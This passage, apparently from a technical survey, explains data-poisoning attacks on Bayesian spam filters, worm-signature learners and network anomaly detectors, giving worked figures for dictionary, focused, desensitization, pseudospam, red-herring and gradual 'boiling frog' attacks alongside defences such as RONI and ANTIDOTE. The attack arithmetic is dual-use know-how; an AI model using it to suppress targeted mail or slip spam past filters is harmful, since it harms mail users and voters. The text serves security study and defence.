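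Rare words are the easiest to corrupt. Suppose the filter from the earlier example, with 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, is also trained on 20 dictionary messages labelled as spam. The score for "meeting", which had appeared in 80 ham messages and 5 spam, rises from 0.06 to 0.24, so it remains a ham word. The score for a colleague's surname that had appeared in three ham messages and no spam rises from 0.07 to 0.86. Huang and colleagues point out that any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, but that most messages contain several. An attack that corrupts nearly all rare words therefore does a lot of damage.

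Nelson and colleagues built inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. One version of the attack used a spelling dictionary of 98,568 words. Another did more damage by using the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, which include slang and misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They concluded that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on.

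The 1% figure understates the attack's size because each message contained a whole dictionary. The researchers note that 204 of the Usenet messages had 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. With 101 messages, the attacker would still have written about three quarters of the text the filter learned from.

Mason, a filter developer who had worked on the 2004 study with Stern, wondered about message size as soon as the results appeared. He suggested limiting how many tokens a filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000, it would take at least 9,000 messages, nearly as many as the whole inbox, to add as much to the spam counts as those 101 did. A user would be much more likely to notice that many.

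### Blocking one particular message

An attacker who knows something about a coming message can use a much shorter list of words. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a client sends the client spam containing the names of the rivals, their products and their employees. The filter learns these words as signs of spam and blocks the bids. This focused attack is the same optimisation with better knowledge of **p**.

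The attacker needs to know only part of the message. In tests with 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker removed the target from the inbox 90% of the time. A partial guess works because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

The exact strength of the attack is less certain. Nelson and colleagues reported that the filter misclassified 32% of the targets with 100 attack messages, an inbox of 5,000 and half the words guessed. A month later, Barreno's *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008) put the figure for an attack of the same size at nearly 100%. Barreno made sure that the borrowed headers correctly described the format of each attack message, which may explain part of the difference. He also expected that the attacks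 might have little overall effect on SpamAssassin, where word statistics are only one of many components.

In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz applied the idea to elections. Helios, an online voting system, emails voters the passwords they need to vote. The emails follow a public template, so an attacker can guess many of the words.

The researchers wrote 50 attack messages of 115 words each, alternating words from Helios emails with words typical of spam. They trained Bogofilter, a free filter similar to SpamBayes, on one attack message at a time, testing it after each one on 12 genuine emails from four invented elections. In some cases fewer than 50 messages pushed a genuine email above Bogofilter's 99% spam threshold, even when the filter had first trained on the full Enron collection. If Bogofilter's automatic learning is on, the user doesn't have to mark the attack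 messages as spam.

The experiment shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. It assumes that voters mark every attack message as spam and don't wonder why their passwords never came. Election officials could warn voters by text message, and voters could add the sender's address to a list of trusted senders. The researchers didn't try the attack on Gmail, because they feared its shared filter would learn to block emails from real Helios elections.

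They called the attack "reverse" because they used "Bayesian poisoning" to mean getting spam delivered. In the Berkeley terms, it is a targeted causative availability attack. "Availability" describes only the effect on the filter, but the attacker could also change the result of an election by choosing which voters never receive a password.

### Testing each message before learning it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The filter's owner trains one small filter without the new message and another with it, then tests both on mail whose labels are known. If the new message causes substantially more mistakes, the owner leaves it out of training.

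In the first trial, the researchers used training sets of 20 messages and test sets of 50, and repeated each comparison five times. Every dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught all the attack messages and no ordinary spam.

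By 2010 Barreno and colleagues had a more careful version. They first measured how much ordinary messages change a filter's accuracy, then rejected any new message whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. The table shows how much ham was still classified as ham when attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages. The figures for focused attacks cover only the targeted messages.

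| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Spelling dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | 0% | 20% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary message but rejected at most a quarter of the focused ones. A dictionary message makes the filter worse at classifying all kinds of ham, so the harm shows up in the test mail. The harm from a focused attack may not show up there, because the attack targets one future message and the test mail may contain nothing like it.

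The defence also makes training about a hundred times slower. When there was no attack, it rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. The filter then caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, perhaps because training on some genuine messages makes a filter less accurate.

A more serious drawback is that RONI may reject, as training data, a new kind of spam that resembles ham, such as spam padded with good words, even when the user has labelled it correctly. The retraining that Lowd and Meek recommended depends on learning from such spam, so a strict RONI filter might recover more slowly from a good word attack.

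Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam alike, so new thresholds might still separate them. In a preliminary test, the adjusted filter never labelled ham as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when only 1% of the inbox was attack mail.

### Giving the attack its own model

RONI needs some mail the owner knows is clean. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the owner may not have any if the filter's first training set already contained poisoned mail. Checking every way of dividing that set into clean and poisoned mail would take far too long.

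They blamed the weakness of naive Bayes on its using a single set of word probabilities for all spam, which lets attack messages distort the picture of real spam. Their filter can use two sets:

$$P(x\mid \text{spam})=\beta_1\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{spam},1)+\beta_2\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{spam},2)$$

The shares β₁ and β₂ add up to 1. When the first training set may already contain the attack, the filter sets the initial word probabilities of group 1 from all mail labelled spam and those of group 2 from the ham. It then estimates how likely each spam-labelled message is to belong to each group, recalculates the word probabilities from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle. Spam-labelled messages that resemble ham collect in group 2. The filter discards a group if the ham model fits most of its messages better than the group's own model does. It decides whether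 to use a second group by applying a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity.

The researchers trained on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages and added as many as 100,000 attack messages. When the attack came during retraining, the accuracy of plain naive Bayes fell rapidly once there were more than 20,000 attack messages, while the two-group filter stayed around 90% throughout. When the attack was in the first training set, the two filters performed about equally against weak attacks, but the two-group filter did far better against strong ones.

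These attack messages were of normal length, and they did serious harm only when they outnumbered all the real mail. The comparison is loose because the filter was not SpamBayes, but it supports Mason's suspicion that the 1% result depended on enormous messages. The test also favoured the defence, because the attack consisted of words drawn at random from the ham model, which is almost exactly what group 2 is initially set up to detect. Messages that mix ham words with spam words, like those in the Helios experiment, would probably be harder to separate.

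### Why spammers had little reason to block ham

Mason thought RONI might be worth adding to a filter, although he hadn't seen spammers use the kind of attack it defends against in the four years since he and Stern described a similar one.

Stern and colleagues had predicted this. In their experiment, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 85% to 67%, which implies that the filter blocked about 235 of 2,412 legitimate messages instead of about 87. But they thought that doing this to real users would take the cooperation of all the biggest spammers. Padding makes a spammer's own messages easier to catch once filters have learned it, so each spammer does better by leaving the padding to the others. They compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

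Nelson and colleagues suggested that a spammer might use their attack, which needs only one sender, to make people switch off their filters. But that sender would do all the work, while every spammer who writes to those people would benefit. In a focused attack, the contractor who blocks a rival's bid keeps the whole gain, so Mason's observation about spammers is little evidence of whether anyone would use a focused attack.

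The Berkeley group had a practical reason for studying attacks that block ham. Huang and colleagues explain that attackers can easily get users to mark a strange message as spam, but have a hard time tricking them into marking spam as ham. To teach a personal filter to accept spam, an attacker would therefore need training messages that don't look like spam to the user. Webmail is an exception, because attackers can open accounts and mislabel the mail themselves.

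## The desensitization attack, which trains a filter to accept spam

In a desensitization attack, the spammer first sends mail that contains no advertising but shares words or headers with the planned spam. Once the filter has learned this mail as legitimate, it treats the shared features as weaker evidence of spam, and the spammer sends the real campaign. Sending the advertisement repeatedly would not have this effect, because users would mark it as spam and the filter would learn from their labels.

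"Desensitization attack" isn't a standard name. Researchers use the term "causative integrity attack", the Berkeley group's name for any attack on training that aims at false negatives. The group studied such attacks on spam filters much less than attacks that block ham. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), uses SpamBayes as the case study for availability attacks and a detector of unusual network traffic for integrity attacks. The textbook that contains *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) divides the subject in the same way.

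### Writing the harmless mail

Barreno and colleagues call their version of the attack "the spam foretold". The spammer has to choose the advertisement first, because the preparatory mail must share its words. In their example, the advertisement reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer rearranges its words to write the preparatory mail, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?"

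A person reads the first version as a sales pitch and the second as a warning against careless shopping. Both consist of the same nine words, and SpamBayes, which records only whether a word occurs, can't tell them apart. (A filter that counts repetitions would notice a second "you".)

The attack works less well on filters that consider word order. Of the eight pairs of neighbouring words in the advertisement, only "do you" also occurs in the warning. A filter that counts phrases, such as CRM114 or Rspamd, would therefore apply much less of what it learned from one message to the other. The spammer could keep longer phrases intact, but then the harmless version would start to read like an advertisement.

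The preparatory mail may also have to get past the filter, a difficulty the watch example doesn't show. In the running example, a harmless note containing "refinance" scores 3.91, and the filter blocks it. If nobody rescues the note from the spam folder, the filter may learn it as spam and increase the word's weight. The spammer can lower the score to 1.14 by adding "meeting". In effect, the attack then begins with a good word attack. Because the note contains no advertisement to spoil, the spammer can add as many good words as necessary.

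### Getting the label and waiting

The filter must then learn the message as ham. This happens if a user who trains on all mail reads a pointless but inoffensive message and doesn't correct the filter's label. A filter that learns automatically can do so even if the user never opens the message. At a webmail service, the spammer can also label the message as ham from accounts they control.

Users who train SpamBayes only on mistakes and unsure messages are harder to attack, because the filter never learns from a harmless message that it correctly delivers as ham. Against these users, the spammer should send messages that the filter will classify as unsure. A message whose only informative words are "refinance" and "meeting" scores 0.56 in SpamBayes, which is unsure, so the user has to classify it. Since the message advertises nothing, the user may well choose ham.

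Barreno and colleagues consider timing the main limitation of the attack, because the filter must retrain on the preparatory mail before the campaign starts. If the filter retrains weekly, waiting two weeks would normally be enough. A spammer who doesn't know the schedule can occasionally send a test advertisement, but users will probably mark the tests as spam and undo some of the preparation.

### Twelve messages or nearly six thousand

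The filter in the running example has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, treats the two classes as equally likely beforehand, and blocks any message that scores above 2. "Refinance" occurs in 100 of the spam messages and 2 of the ham. If the filter learns *k* more messages containing the word as ham, the word's weight becomes

$$\ln\frac{100/1000}{(2+k)/(1000+k)}$$

Eleven messages reduce the weight of "refinance" from 3.91 to 2.05, and the twelfth reduces it to 1.98, which lets the original advertisement through. The 12 messages make up only 0.6% of the training mail, but they have a large effect because the word was very rare in ham. They raise its count there from 2 to 14.

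If the filter instead learns all of the spammer's mail as spam, messages containing "refinance" only make the word stronger evidence. The spammer has to dilute the spam class with messages that lack the word, as Graham-Cumming did with his flood of junk. After *d* such messages the weight is

$$\ln\frac{100/(1000+d)}{2/1000}=\ln\frac{50{,}000}{1000+d}$$

The weight falls to 2 when the filter has learned 50,000/*e*², or about 6,767, spam messages. It has already learned 1,000, so the spammer must send 5,767 more. That is about 480 times as many as with the ham label, so the label is the spammer's main obstacle.

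Dilution is even less effective if the filter estimates how common spam is from its training mail. The first term of the naive Bayes formula then rises by exactly as much as the weight of "refinance" falls, so dilution doesn't help an advertisement with only one word typical of spam. It still helps an advertisement with several such words, because it lowers the weight of each word while the first term rises only once. SpamBayes lacks this protection because it assumes that spam and ham are equally likely, whatever mail it has trained on.

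A more typical advertisement has several spammy words. Suppose it contains three with the same counts as "refinance", for a score of 11.74. The spammer then needs 53 messages labelled ham that each contain all three words, or 24,671 messages labelled spam that contain none of them. The number of messages needed also grows with the training set. If the filter is trained on 250,000 messages of each kind, and "refinance" is as common in each class as before, it takes about 2,900 messages labelled ham to get the original advertisement through.

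Barreno and colleagues expected words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra", to be harder to desensitize. If a word occurs in 400 of the 1,000 spam messages and in one ham message, its weight is 5.99, and the spammer needs 57 messages labelled ham instead of 12. That is still a small number, and the harder part will probably be writing a message about Viagra that 57 users, or one user 57 times, will accept as ordinary mail.

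Dilution has the advantage for the spammer that it doesn't require anyone to mistake a message for ham. It can also take fewer messages against some filters. Graham-Cumming noted that a filter may calculate a word's frequency from the total number of words in spam, not from the number of messages. The spammer can then put many random words into each message. If the 1,000 original spam messages average 200 words each, about 115 messages of 10,000 random words would dilute the spam class as much as the 5,767 messages above. The limit on message size that Mason suggested would prevent most of this reduction.

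### The pseudospam attack on SpamBayes

The dictionary and focused attacks that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested in 2008 both make the filter block ham. Nelson and colleagues' *Misleading Learners* (2009) added a third attack, which gets spam into the victim's inbox. Nelson's thesis calls this the pseudospam attack, describes it in detail, and drops the earlier assumption that the filter always learns the attacker's mail as spam.

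A pseudospam message looks harmless to a person but has some characteristics of real spam, such as its headers. The spammer can take the body from a newspaper, a book or someone's legitimate mail. When the filter learns the message as ham, the headers become evidence of ham, which helps later spam from the same sender pass the filter.

This differs from the watch example because the preparatory mail need not contain any of the words in the advertisement. Suppose the filter in the running example is SpamBayes, and the spammer's mail has five header tokens that the filter has never seen. After the filter learns 12 such messages as ham, each of these tokens scores 0.018. "Refinance" still scores 0.98, so an advertisement with no other telling token remains spam. Adding the five header tokens, which are now evidence of ham, lowers the advertisement's score to 0.10, and the filter classifies it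 as ham.

New tokens are well suited to this because they have not occurred in earlier messages. Twelve messages almost entirely determine the score of such a token, but barely change the score of a word that has already occurred in thousands of messages.

Nelson tested the attack on inboxes of 10,000 messages, built as in the group's other experiments. For each attack, he picked a spam message at random and combined its headers with the bodies of legitimate emails. He took the header fields that describe a message's format from the legitimate email to make the result plausible. He trained the filter on these messages as ham, then tested it on spam with the chosen headers.

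Without the attack, SpamBayes failed to label about 10% of this spam as spam. That share rose to more than 80% when attack messages made up about 1% of the training set, and to nearly 90% when they made up somewhat less than 10%. (Nelson describes the 1% as "a few hundred" emails, although 1% of 10,000 is only about 100.) These percentages include messages labelled unsure as well as ham, so some of this spam might not reach the inbox.

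The attack hardly affected other mail. Other spammers' messages had different headers, so SpamBayes still classified them as spam. Legitimate mail might even get a lower spam score because it shared words with the attack messages.

The experiment shows the effect of the filter learning the messages as ham, but it doesn't measure how often the filter would learn them that way. Nelson admits that the case for the pseudospam attack is less compelling than for the other two, because the attack relies on users mistaking the messages for ham or failing to correct the filter. He also tested the attack when the user isn't fooled and the filter learns the messages as spam. The share of ordinary spam that SpamBayes labelled unsure or ham then rose to nearly 15% as the number of attack messages grew, with no substantial effect on ham.

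Nelson found this surprising. Dilution may partly explain it, since the additional messages reduced the share of training spam containing any other spammer's usual words. The focused attack had a similar side effect. But the legitimate bodies must also have made many ordinary words look more like spam, which should have pushed scores the other way, so dilution probably isn't the whole explanation. Other spammers benefited, but the sender's own headers would have become stronger evidence of spam, so a failed attempt would probably make that sender's later mail easier to block.

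The group's RONI defence might catch some desensitization attacks. If a harmless message containing "refinance" makes a small test filter miss other people's refinancing spam, the test will show the damage. The test won't detect a message that affects only headers used by a single spammer, because the test mail contains no spam with those headers. Nelson's experiments with RONI covered only the dictionary and focused attacks.

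### Planting a feature and then dropping it

An attacker can also mislead a learner when every training label is correct. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) demonstrated this on Polygraph, a system that learns to recognise computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between machines. Polygraph is meant for worms that disguise most of their code differently in each copy. One of its learning methods collects samples of a worm, uses every string of bytes that occurs in all of them as the worm's signature, and blocks any traffic that contains the whole signature.

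In a red herring attack, the worm's author adds strings that the worm doesn't need. If all the early copies contain the same 400 unneeded strings, Polygraph includes all 400 in the signature. The author then leaves one string out of the next copies, and the signature doesn't match any of those copies. Once Polygraph has updated the signature from a new sample, the author leaves out another string, and can do this up to 400 times.

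This version requires the author to find out when the signature changes. In a simpler version, each copy includes each of the α useless strings with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about α*p*^s of the strings will have occurred in all of them by chance. Polygraph puts these in the signature, which then misses new copies at the rate

$$F(s)=1-p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}$$

With 400 strings and a probability of 0.995, the signature still contains about 242 useless strings after 100 samples and misses 70% of new copies. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula with a real attack on a web server. The attack already needed 800 bytes of padding, so 400 two-byte strings fit without making it longer.

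They also simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, assuming that every update to the signature reached all of them instantly. Without the useless strings, Polygraph stopped the worm after it had infected 4,990 machines, about 0.5%. With them, the worm infected 330,000 if its author dropped the strings one at a time and 305,000 if each copy included them at random. Hamsa, a later system that stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false positives, missed only 5% of new copies of the random version, while Polygraph missed 70%.

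A spammer could try the same thing by putting a made-up word in every advertisement until the filter relies on it, then leaving it out. This normally fails against naive Bayes. If the made-up word has a weight of 6, the "refinance" offer scores 9.91 with it and 3.91 without it, and the filter blocks both. Learning the made-up word doesn't weaken the evidence from the other words. Newsome and colleagues found that Polygraph's naive Bayes method resists both versions of the attack for this reason.

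That resistance depends on how the filter's owner sets the threshold. Polygraph sets it using innocent traffic, where the made-up features don't occur. If the owner instead set the threshold as high as possible while still catching all the spam in training, the made-up word would raise the threshold along with the spam scores. In the example, the threshold could rise to just below 9.91, and the filter would then deliver the offer once the spammer left the word out.

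Newsome and colleagues didn't test a logistic regression filter, but it might also be vulnerable because it divides weight between words that occur together. If it split the weight of 3.91 equally between "refinance" and a made-up word that always accompanied it, "refinance" alone would score 1.96, just under the threshold. The attack would probably work only after most of the older "refinance" spam, which lacks the made-up word, had dropped out of the training set.

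### Forcing the owner to raise the threshold

Newsome and colleagues found another attack, the correlated outlier attack, that does work against naive Bayes with correctly labelled samples, and they thought spammers could use it too. The spammer picks words that tend to occur together in a small share of legitimate mail, such as those in a job offer, and puts a few of them in each advertisement.

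Suppose ten such words occur together in 5% of ham, and every spam contains three of them, chosen at random. Each word then occurs in 30% of spam, so its weight is ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79. The "refinance" offer with three of the words scores 3.91 + 3 × 1.79 = 9.29. A genuine job offer that contains all ten words scores 17.9. Any threshold low enough to block the "refinance" offer also blocks the job offer. The owner has to either accept these false positives or raise the threshold until the spam gets through.

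Barreno and colleagues classify this as an availability attack, because its direct effect is to make legitimate mail look like spam. An owner who can't tolerate that may raise the threshold for classifying mail as spam, which lets more spam through and turns the attack into an integrity attack. Users' caution may have a similar effect. Newsome and colleagues suggested that an experienced user might hesitate to mark such an advertisement as spam for fear of losing real job offers, so the filter would be trained without that label.

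They expected an attack tailored to one person to work but not to be profitable. A spammer might do better using the jargon of a whole profession. They didn't test the attack on a spam filter, and the result would depend on how the filter selects words and sets its threshold. SpamBayes's fixed thresholds, for example, wouldn't rise unless someone changed them.

### Desensitization compared with evasion and blocking ham

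The table compares desensitization with a good word attack, which evades the filter as it stands, and with an availability attack on its training.

| | Good word attack | Desensitization attack | Availability attack on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the attacker needs | None | Ham, or spam in very large numbers | Usually spam |
| When it takes effect | At once | After retraining | After retraining |
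| What the user may notice | Advertisements with odd padding | Pointless harmless mail, then unpadded spam | Missing legitimate mail |
| What ends it | The filter learns the padding as spam | The filter learns enough of the campaign as spam, or the preparatory mail leaves the training set | The owner removes the attack mail or resets the filter |

A good word attack is usually the better choice for a single campaign, because the spammer doesn't need to get messages labeled or wait for the filter to retrain. Desensitization is more attractive when padding would spoil the advertisement or when the spammer plans to send many messages. It also suits a filter that the spammer can't probe. For example, attackers can't interact directly with DeepQuarantine, a learning component of the security company Kaspersky's anti-spam system. An article on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, rates poisoned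 training data as far more dangerous to DeepQuarantine than messages written to fool the trained model.

The effect lasts longer if the spammer sends more preparatory mail than the minimum. After the minimum of 12 messages, "refinance" weighs 1.98, and its weight rises above 2 again once the filter has learned three of the campaign's messages as spam. After 50 preparatory messages, the weight is 0.70, and the filter has to learn 420. A filter that learns each correction immediately could recover from the 12-message attack within minutes, but one that retrains every week would let it work for days unless it has other defences.

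The owner could wait before learning new mail as ham, to give users time to correct wrong labels. Polygraph similarly takes its examples of innocent traffic from old recordings, made before the worm's author is likely to have known which weakness the worm would exploit. The delay is less useful against spam, because spammers know what they want to sell long in advance. Newsome and colleagues showed that it can fail even against worms, since a patient attacker can plant useless features in innocent traffic before finding any weakness.

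Desensitization is also harder to notice than an attack that blocks legitimate mail, because someone eventually complains when such mail goes missing. In Nelson's experiment, other mail was almost unaffected. When Graham-Cumming sent his filter 40 junk messages for every real spam, it stopped blocking a legitimate message that it had blocked before. An owner who watched only for lost mail would have thought the filter was improving.

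The preparatory mail could be a warning, but it is ambiguous. Nelson reproduced several odd messages his colleagues had received that were full of rare words and advertised nothing. He thought they might be attempts to poison a filter with a dictionary or focused attack, though he hadn't seen enough of them to affect a large commercial service. Such messages make a filter more likely to block mail containing ordinary words if it learns them as spam, but would help the sender's later mail get through if it learns them as ham. Their content therefore doesn't show which effect the sender wanted. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the known attacks by real spammers still tended to be exploratory, disguising spammy content or adding innocent words without trying to influence training.

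## Moving a retrained detector step by step, 2006 to 2012

A filter that trains on its own verdicts seems to have some protection against desensitization, because it learns as ham only what it already accepts. An attacker who wants it to accept something far outside that range has to move it there in steps, with training messages each just acceptable enough for the filter to learn. From 2006, researchers worked out how many steps and messages this takes for anomaly detectors, which learn only what normal activity looks like and flag whatever doesn't resemble it.

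The question arose from a detector that Nelson and his colleagues had built to look for viruses in the mail leaving a user's computer. It used features such as the number of attachments and how often the user sent mail. Nelson admits they never considered that an attacker might contaminate its training mail, and this oversight prompted his first work on the subject.

### A sphere that follows its data

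Nelson analysed a simpler detector than the one they had built, and Barreno and colleagues published the result in their 2006 paper. Each message, or each piece of network traffic, is a point whose coordinates are its features. The detector averages its training points, draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average (a hypersphere if there are more than three features), and treats everything outside as an anomaly. When it retrains, it adds the new points that fell inside the sphere, keeps all the old ones, and recalculates the centre.

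The attacker wants the detector to accept a target outside the sphere, and knows exactly how the detector works. The best training point is where the line from the centre to the target crosses the sphere's surface. The detector would reject a point further out, and any other point it accepts would move the centre less far towards the target.

If the detector has *M*_{i−1} points before round *i* and *M*_i after it, the attacker's new points move the centre by 1 − *M*_{i−1}/*M*_i of a radius. Over *T* rounds of retraining, the total movement in radii is

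$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}\right)=T-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

The centre can move at most one radius per round, so a single batch, however large, won't reach a distant target. Points from earlier rounds also reduce how far each new batch moves the centre. If the detector starts with 1,000 points, the attacker's first 1,000 move the centre by half a radius, but the next 1,000 move it by only a third of a radius.

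The attacker does best by increasing the total by the same factor in every round. (Nelson showed that this is equivalent to stacking blocks so that they reach as far as possible over the edge of a cliff.) With *N* initial points, the number of attack points *A* must then satisfy

$$A\ \ge\ N\left[\left(1-\frac{D}{T}\right)^{-T}-1\right]\ \ge\ N\left(e^{D}-1\right)$$

The table gives the minimum number of attack points for a detector that starts with 1,000.

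| Rounds of retraining | To move one radius | To move two radii |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,160 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 1,868 | 8,313 |
| 52 | 1,745 | 6,687 |
| No limit | 1,718 | 6,389 |

Spreading the attack over more rounds of retraining reduces the number of points the attacker needs, but the benefit soon becomes small. If the detector retrains weekly, moving it by one radius takes only 123 fewer points over a year than over ten weeks. Distance has a larger effect, because with unlimited rounds each further radius multiplies the total number of points in the detector by *e*, or about 2.7.

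A detector with no initial data is far easier to move. The first attack point becomes the centre, which the model counts as a move of one full radius, and the bound becomes

$$A\ \ge\ \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}\ \ge\ e^{D-1}$$

Moving the detector's centre three radii in four rounds takes at least 27 points, added in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18. With ten rounds, this lower bound falls to about 10. An attacker who adds one point per round moves the centre by one radius, then 1/2, then 1/3 of a radius and so on, and passes three radii with the eleventh point.

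These bounds assume that the attacker supplies all the new training data once the attack starts. A real attacker has to compete with legitimate traffic, which pulls the centre back. The model also assumes that the detector keeps every point forever, which makes it harder to attack. Nelson points out that such a detector becomes steadily worse at following ordinary changes in its data, and following those changes is the purpose of retraining it.

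### When the detector forgets

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, examined a detector that keeps a fixed number of points, *n*, and drops an old one whenever it learns a new one. In the simplest version, the point it removes is an imaginary one at the current centre. Each attack point then moves the centre by 1/*n* of a radius, however many came before it, so after *i* attack points

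$$D=\frac{i}{n}$$

With *n* = 1,000, moving the detector five radii takes 5,000 points, compared with more than 147,000 for a detector that started with 1,000 points and kept every point. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest one is no safer.

Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point nearest to the new one. This should keep the training data varied, which might be expected to slow the attack. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and it moved faster when the data had more features. They then attacked a detector trained on 250 real web requests, using 20 kinds of exploit as targets. The attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the training points to get an exploit accepted.

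A larger *n* slows the attack, but it slows the detector's response to legitimate changes as well.

### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

Kloft and Laskov's more encouraging result concerns an attacker who supplies only a share ν of the new training points. The rest are legitimate and, on average, lie at the original centre. Each attack point pushes the centre forward by the same amount, while each legitimate point pulls it back in proportion to how far it has already moved. The expected position changes from one point to the next by

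$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)\,E(D_i)}{n}$$

The push and the pull balance when *D* = ν/(1 − ν), and on average the centre never moves beyond that distance. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move it by about 0.05 radii, and one with 10% by about 0.11. Moving it a full radius takes half the traffic. An attack with less than the necessary share fails however long it lasts, which is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound.

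The calculation assumes that the detector goes on accepting all legitimate points. In practice, as the sphere moves towards the target, some legitimate points on the far side fall outside it. The detector stops learning from them, the attacker's share of what it does learn rises, and the sphere can move faster. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false positive rate and, if it exceeds a limit α, restore an earlier version of the detector and suspend learning. The limit on the average movement then becomes

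$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With ν at 15% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.182 radii instead of 0.176, so the safeguard preserves most of the original guarantee.

In the web traffic, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere. Kloft and Laskov calculated from these distances that an attacker would need to generate between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. When they simulated the most demanding case, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. That is a lot of traffic to generate at a popular website but may not be much at a quiet one.

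The exponential bound would have offered little protection against these exploits because they were so close to the boundary. Moving a detector of 1,000 points by 0.18 radii takes about 197 attack points if it keeps all its data and 180 if it discards old points as new ones arrive. Keeping all the data helps much only when the attacker's target is far from normal data.

### Boiling the frog

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested gradual poisoning on a more realistic detector. The detector monitored Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites, for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. It measured the traffic on 54 links every five minutes and used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, four such directions captured most of the normal variation. The detector raised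 an alarm when these directions left too much traffic unexplained.

The attacker planned to flood one route through the network, and prepared by adding junk traffic, or chaff, to that route. The best practical strategy was to add chaff when traffic was already heavier than average, and to add more the heavier it was. This increased the variation on the route. PCA follows variation, so one of its directions turned towards the route, and the later flood looked more like a normal fluctuation.

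The researchers first tried this within a single week of training. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry raised the share of floods the detector missed from 3.67% to 28% by increasing the average traffic on the links by 10%. An attacker who could see the whole network and knew its future traffic raised the share to 38% with the same increase. Rubinstein and colleagues considered these abilities unrealistic and included them to find the limits of the attack.

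The slower version is named after the folk tale of a frog that stays in water as it is gradually heated to boiling. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, minus anything it flagged as anomalous. The attacker starts with a little chaff and multiplies the amount by a fixed factor each week. Most of the first week's chaff escapes detection and enters the training data, so the next model tolerates slightly more. Although the detector starts from scratch each week and keeps no old data, each model still influences the next because its flags determine which traffic is left out of the training data.

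The experiment compared weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. A factor of 1.15 doubles the chaff in five weeks, while a factor of 1.01 takes about 70. With the two larger factors, the share of missed floods rose sharply within a few weeks. The two smaller ones took many weeks to have the same effect but made the attack harder to notice. Rubinstein and colleagues found that a gradual attack could eventually cause as many misses as a one-week attack, with far less chaff.

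They ran this test on artificial traffic, modelled on one real week, because the six months of Abilene data changed too much for the PCA detector to work reliably from one week to the next. They argued that steady traffic should be the easy case for the detector, which makes its failure more convincing. That is reasonable, but it means nobody saw how the attack would fare amid the ordinary changes of a real network, which might hide the growing chaff or undo some of its effect.

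### A detector that ignores extremes

PCA is vulnerable because it measures variation by squaring distances, so a few extreme values have a large effect on the result. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1.6. Changing the 5 to 50 raises it to 21.

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, uses a measure based on medians:

$$\text{MAD}=1.486\times\operatorname{median}_i\bigl|r_i-\operatorname{median}_j(r_j)\bigr|$$

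For both sets of numbers the median is 3 and the median distance from it is 1, so the change from 5 to 50 has no effect. ANTIDOTE uses an existing method, PCA-GRID, to search for the directions in which this median distance is largest. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians and assumes that large deviations are more common than in a normal distribution. The researchers found that the standard threshold was far too low for the new method and would have flagged too much normal traffic.

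With 10% chaff, the standard detector became much worse at telling floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse. As the chaff increased further, the standard detector's performance approached random guessing. ANTIDOTE was more robust on nearly all of the network's 144 routes, and lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack. It also rejected more of the poisoned training data, which matters in a gradual attack because chaff that gets into one week's training makes the detector more likely to accept the next week's. The defence substantially reduced the attacker's success but didn't eliminate it.

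### What carries over to spam filters

Spam filters that label their own training mail create a similar loop. Forgetting also matters in the same way. A filter that keeps all its old mail becomes harder to desensitize as its counts grow, but also slower to learn to recognize new spam.

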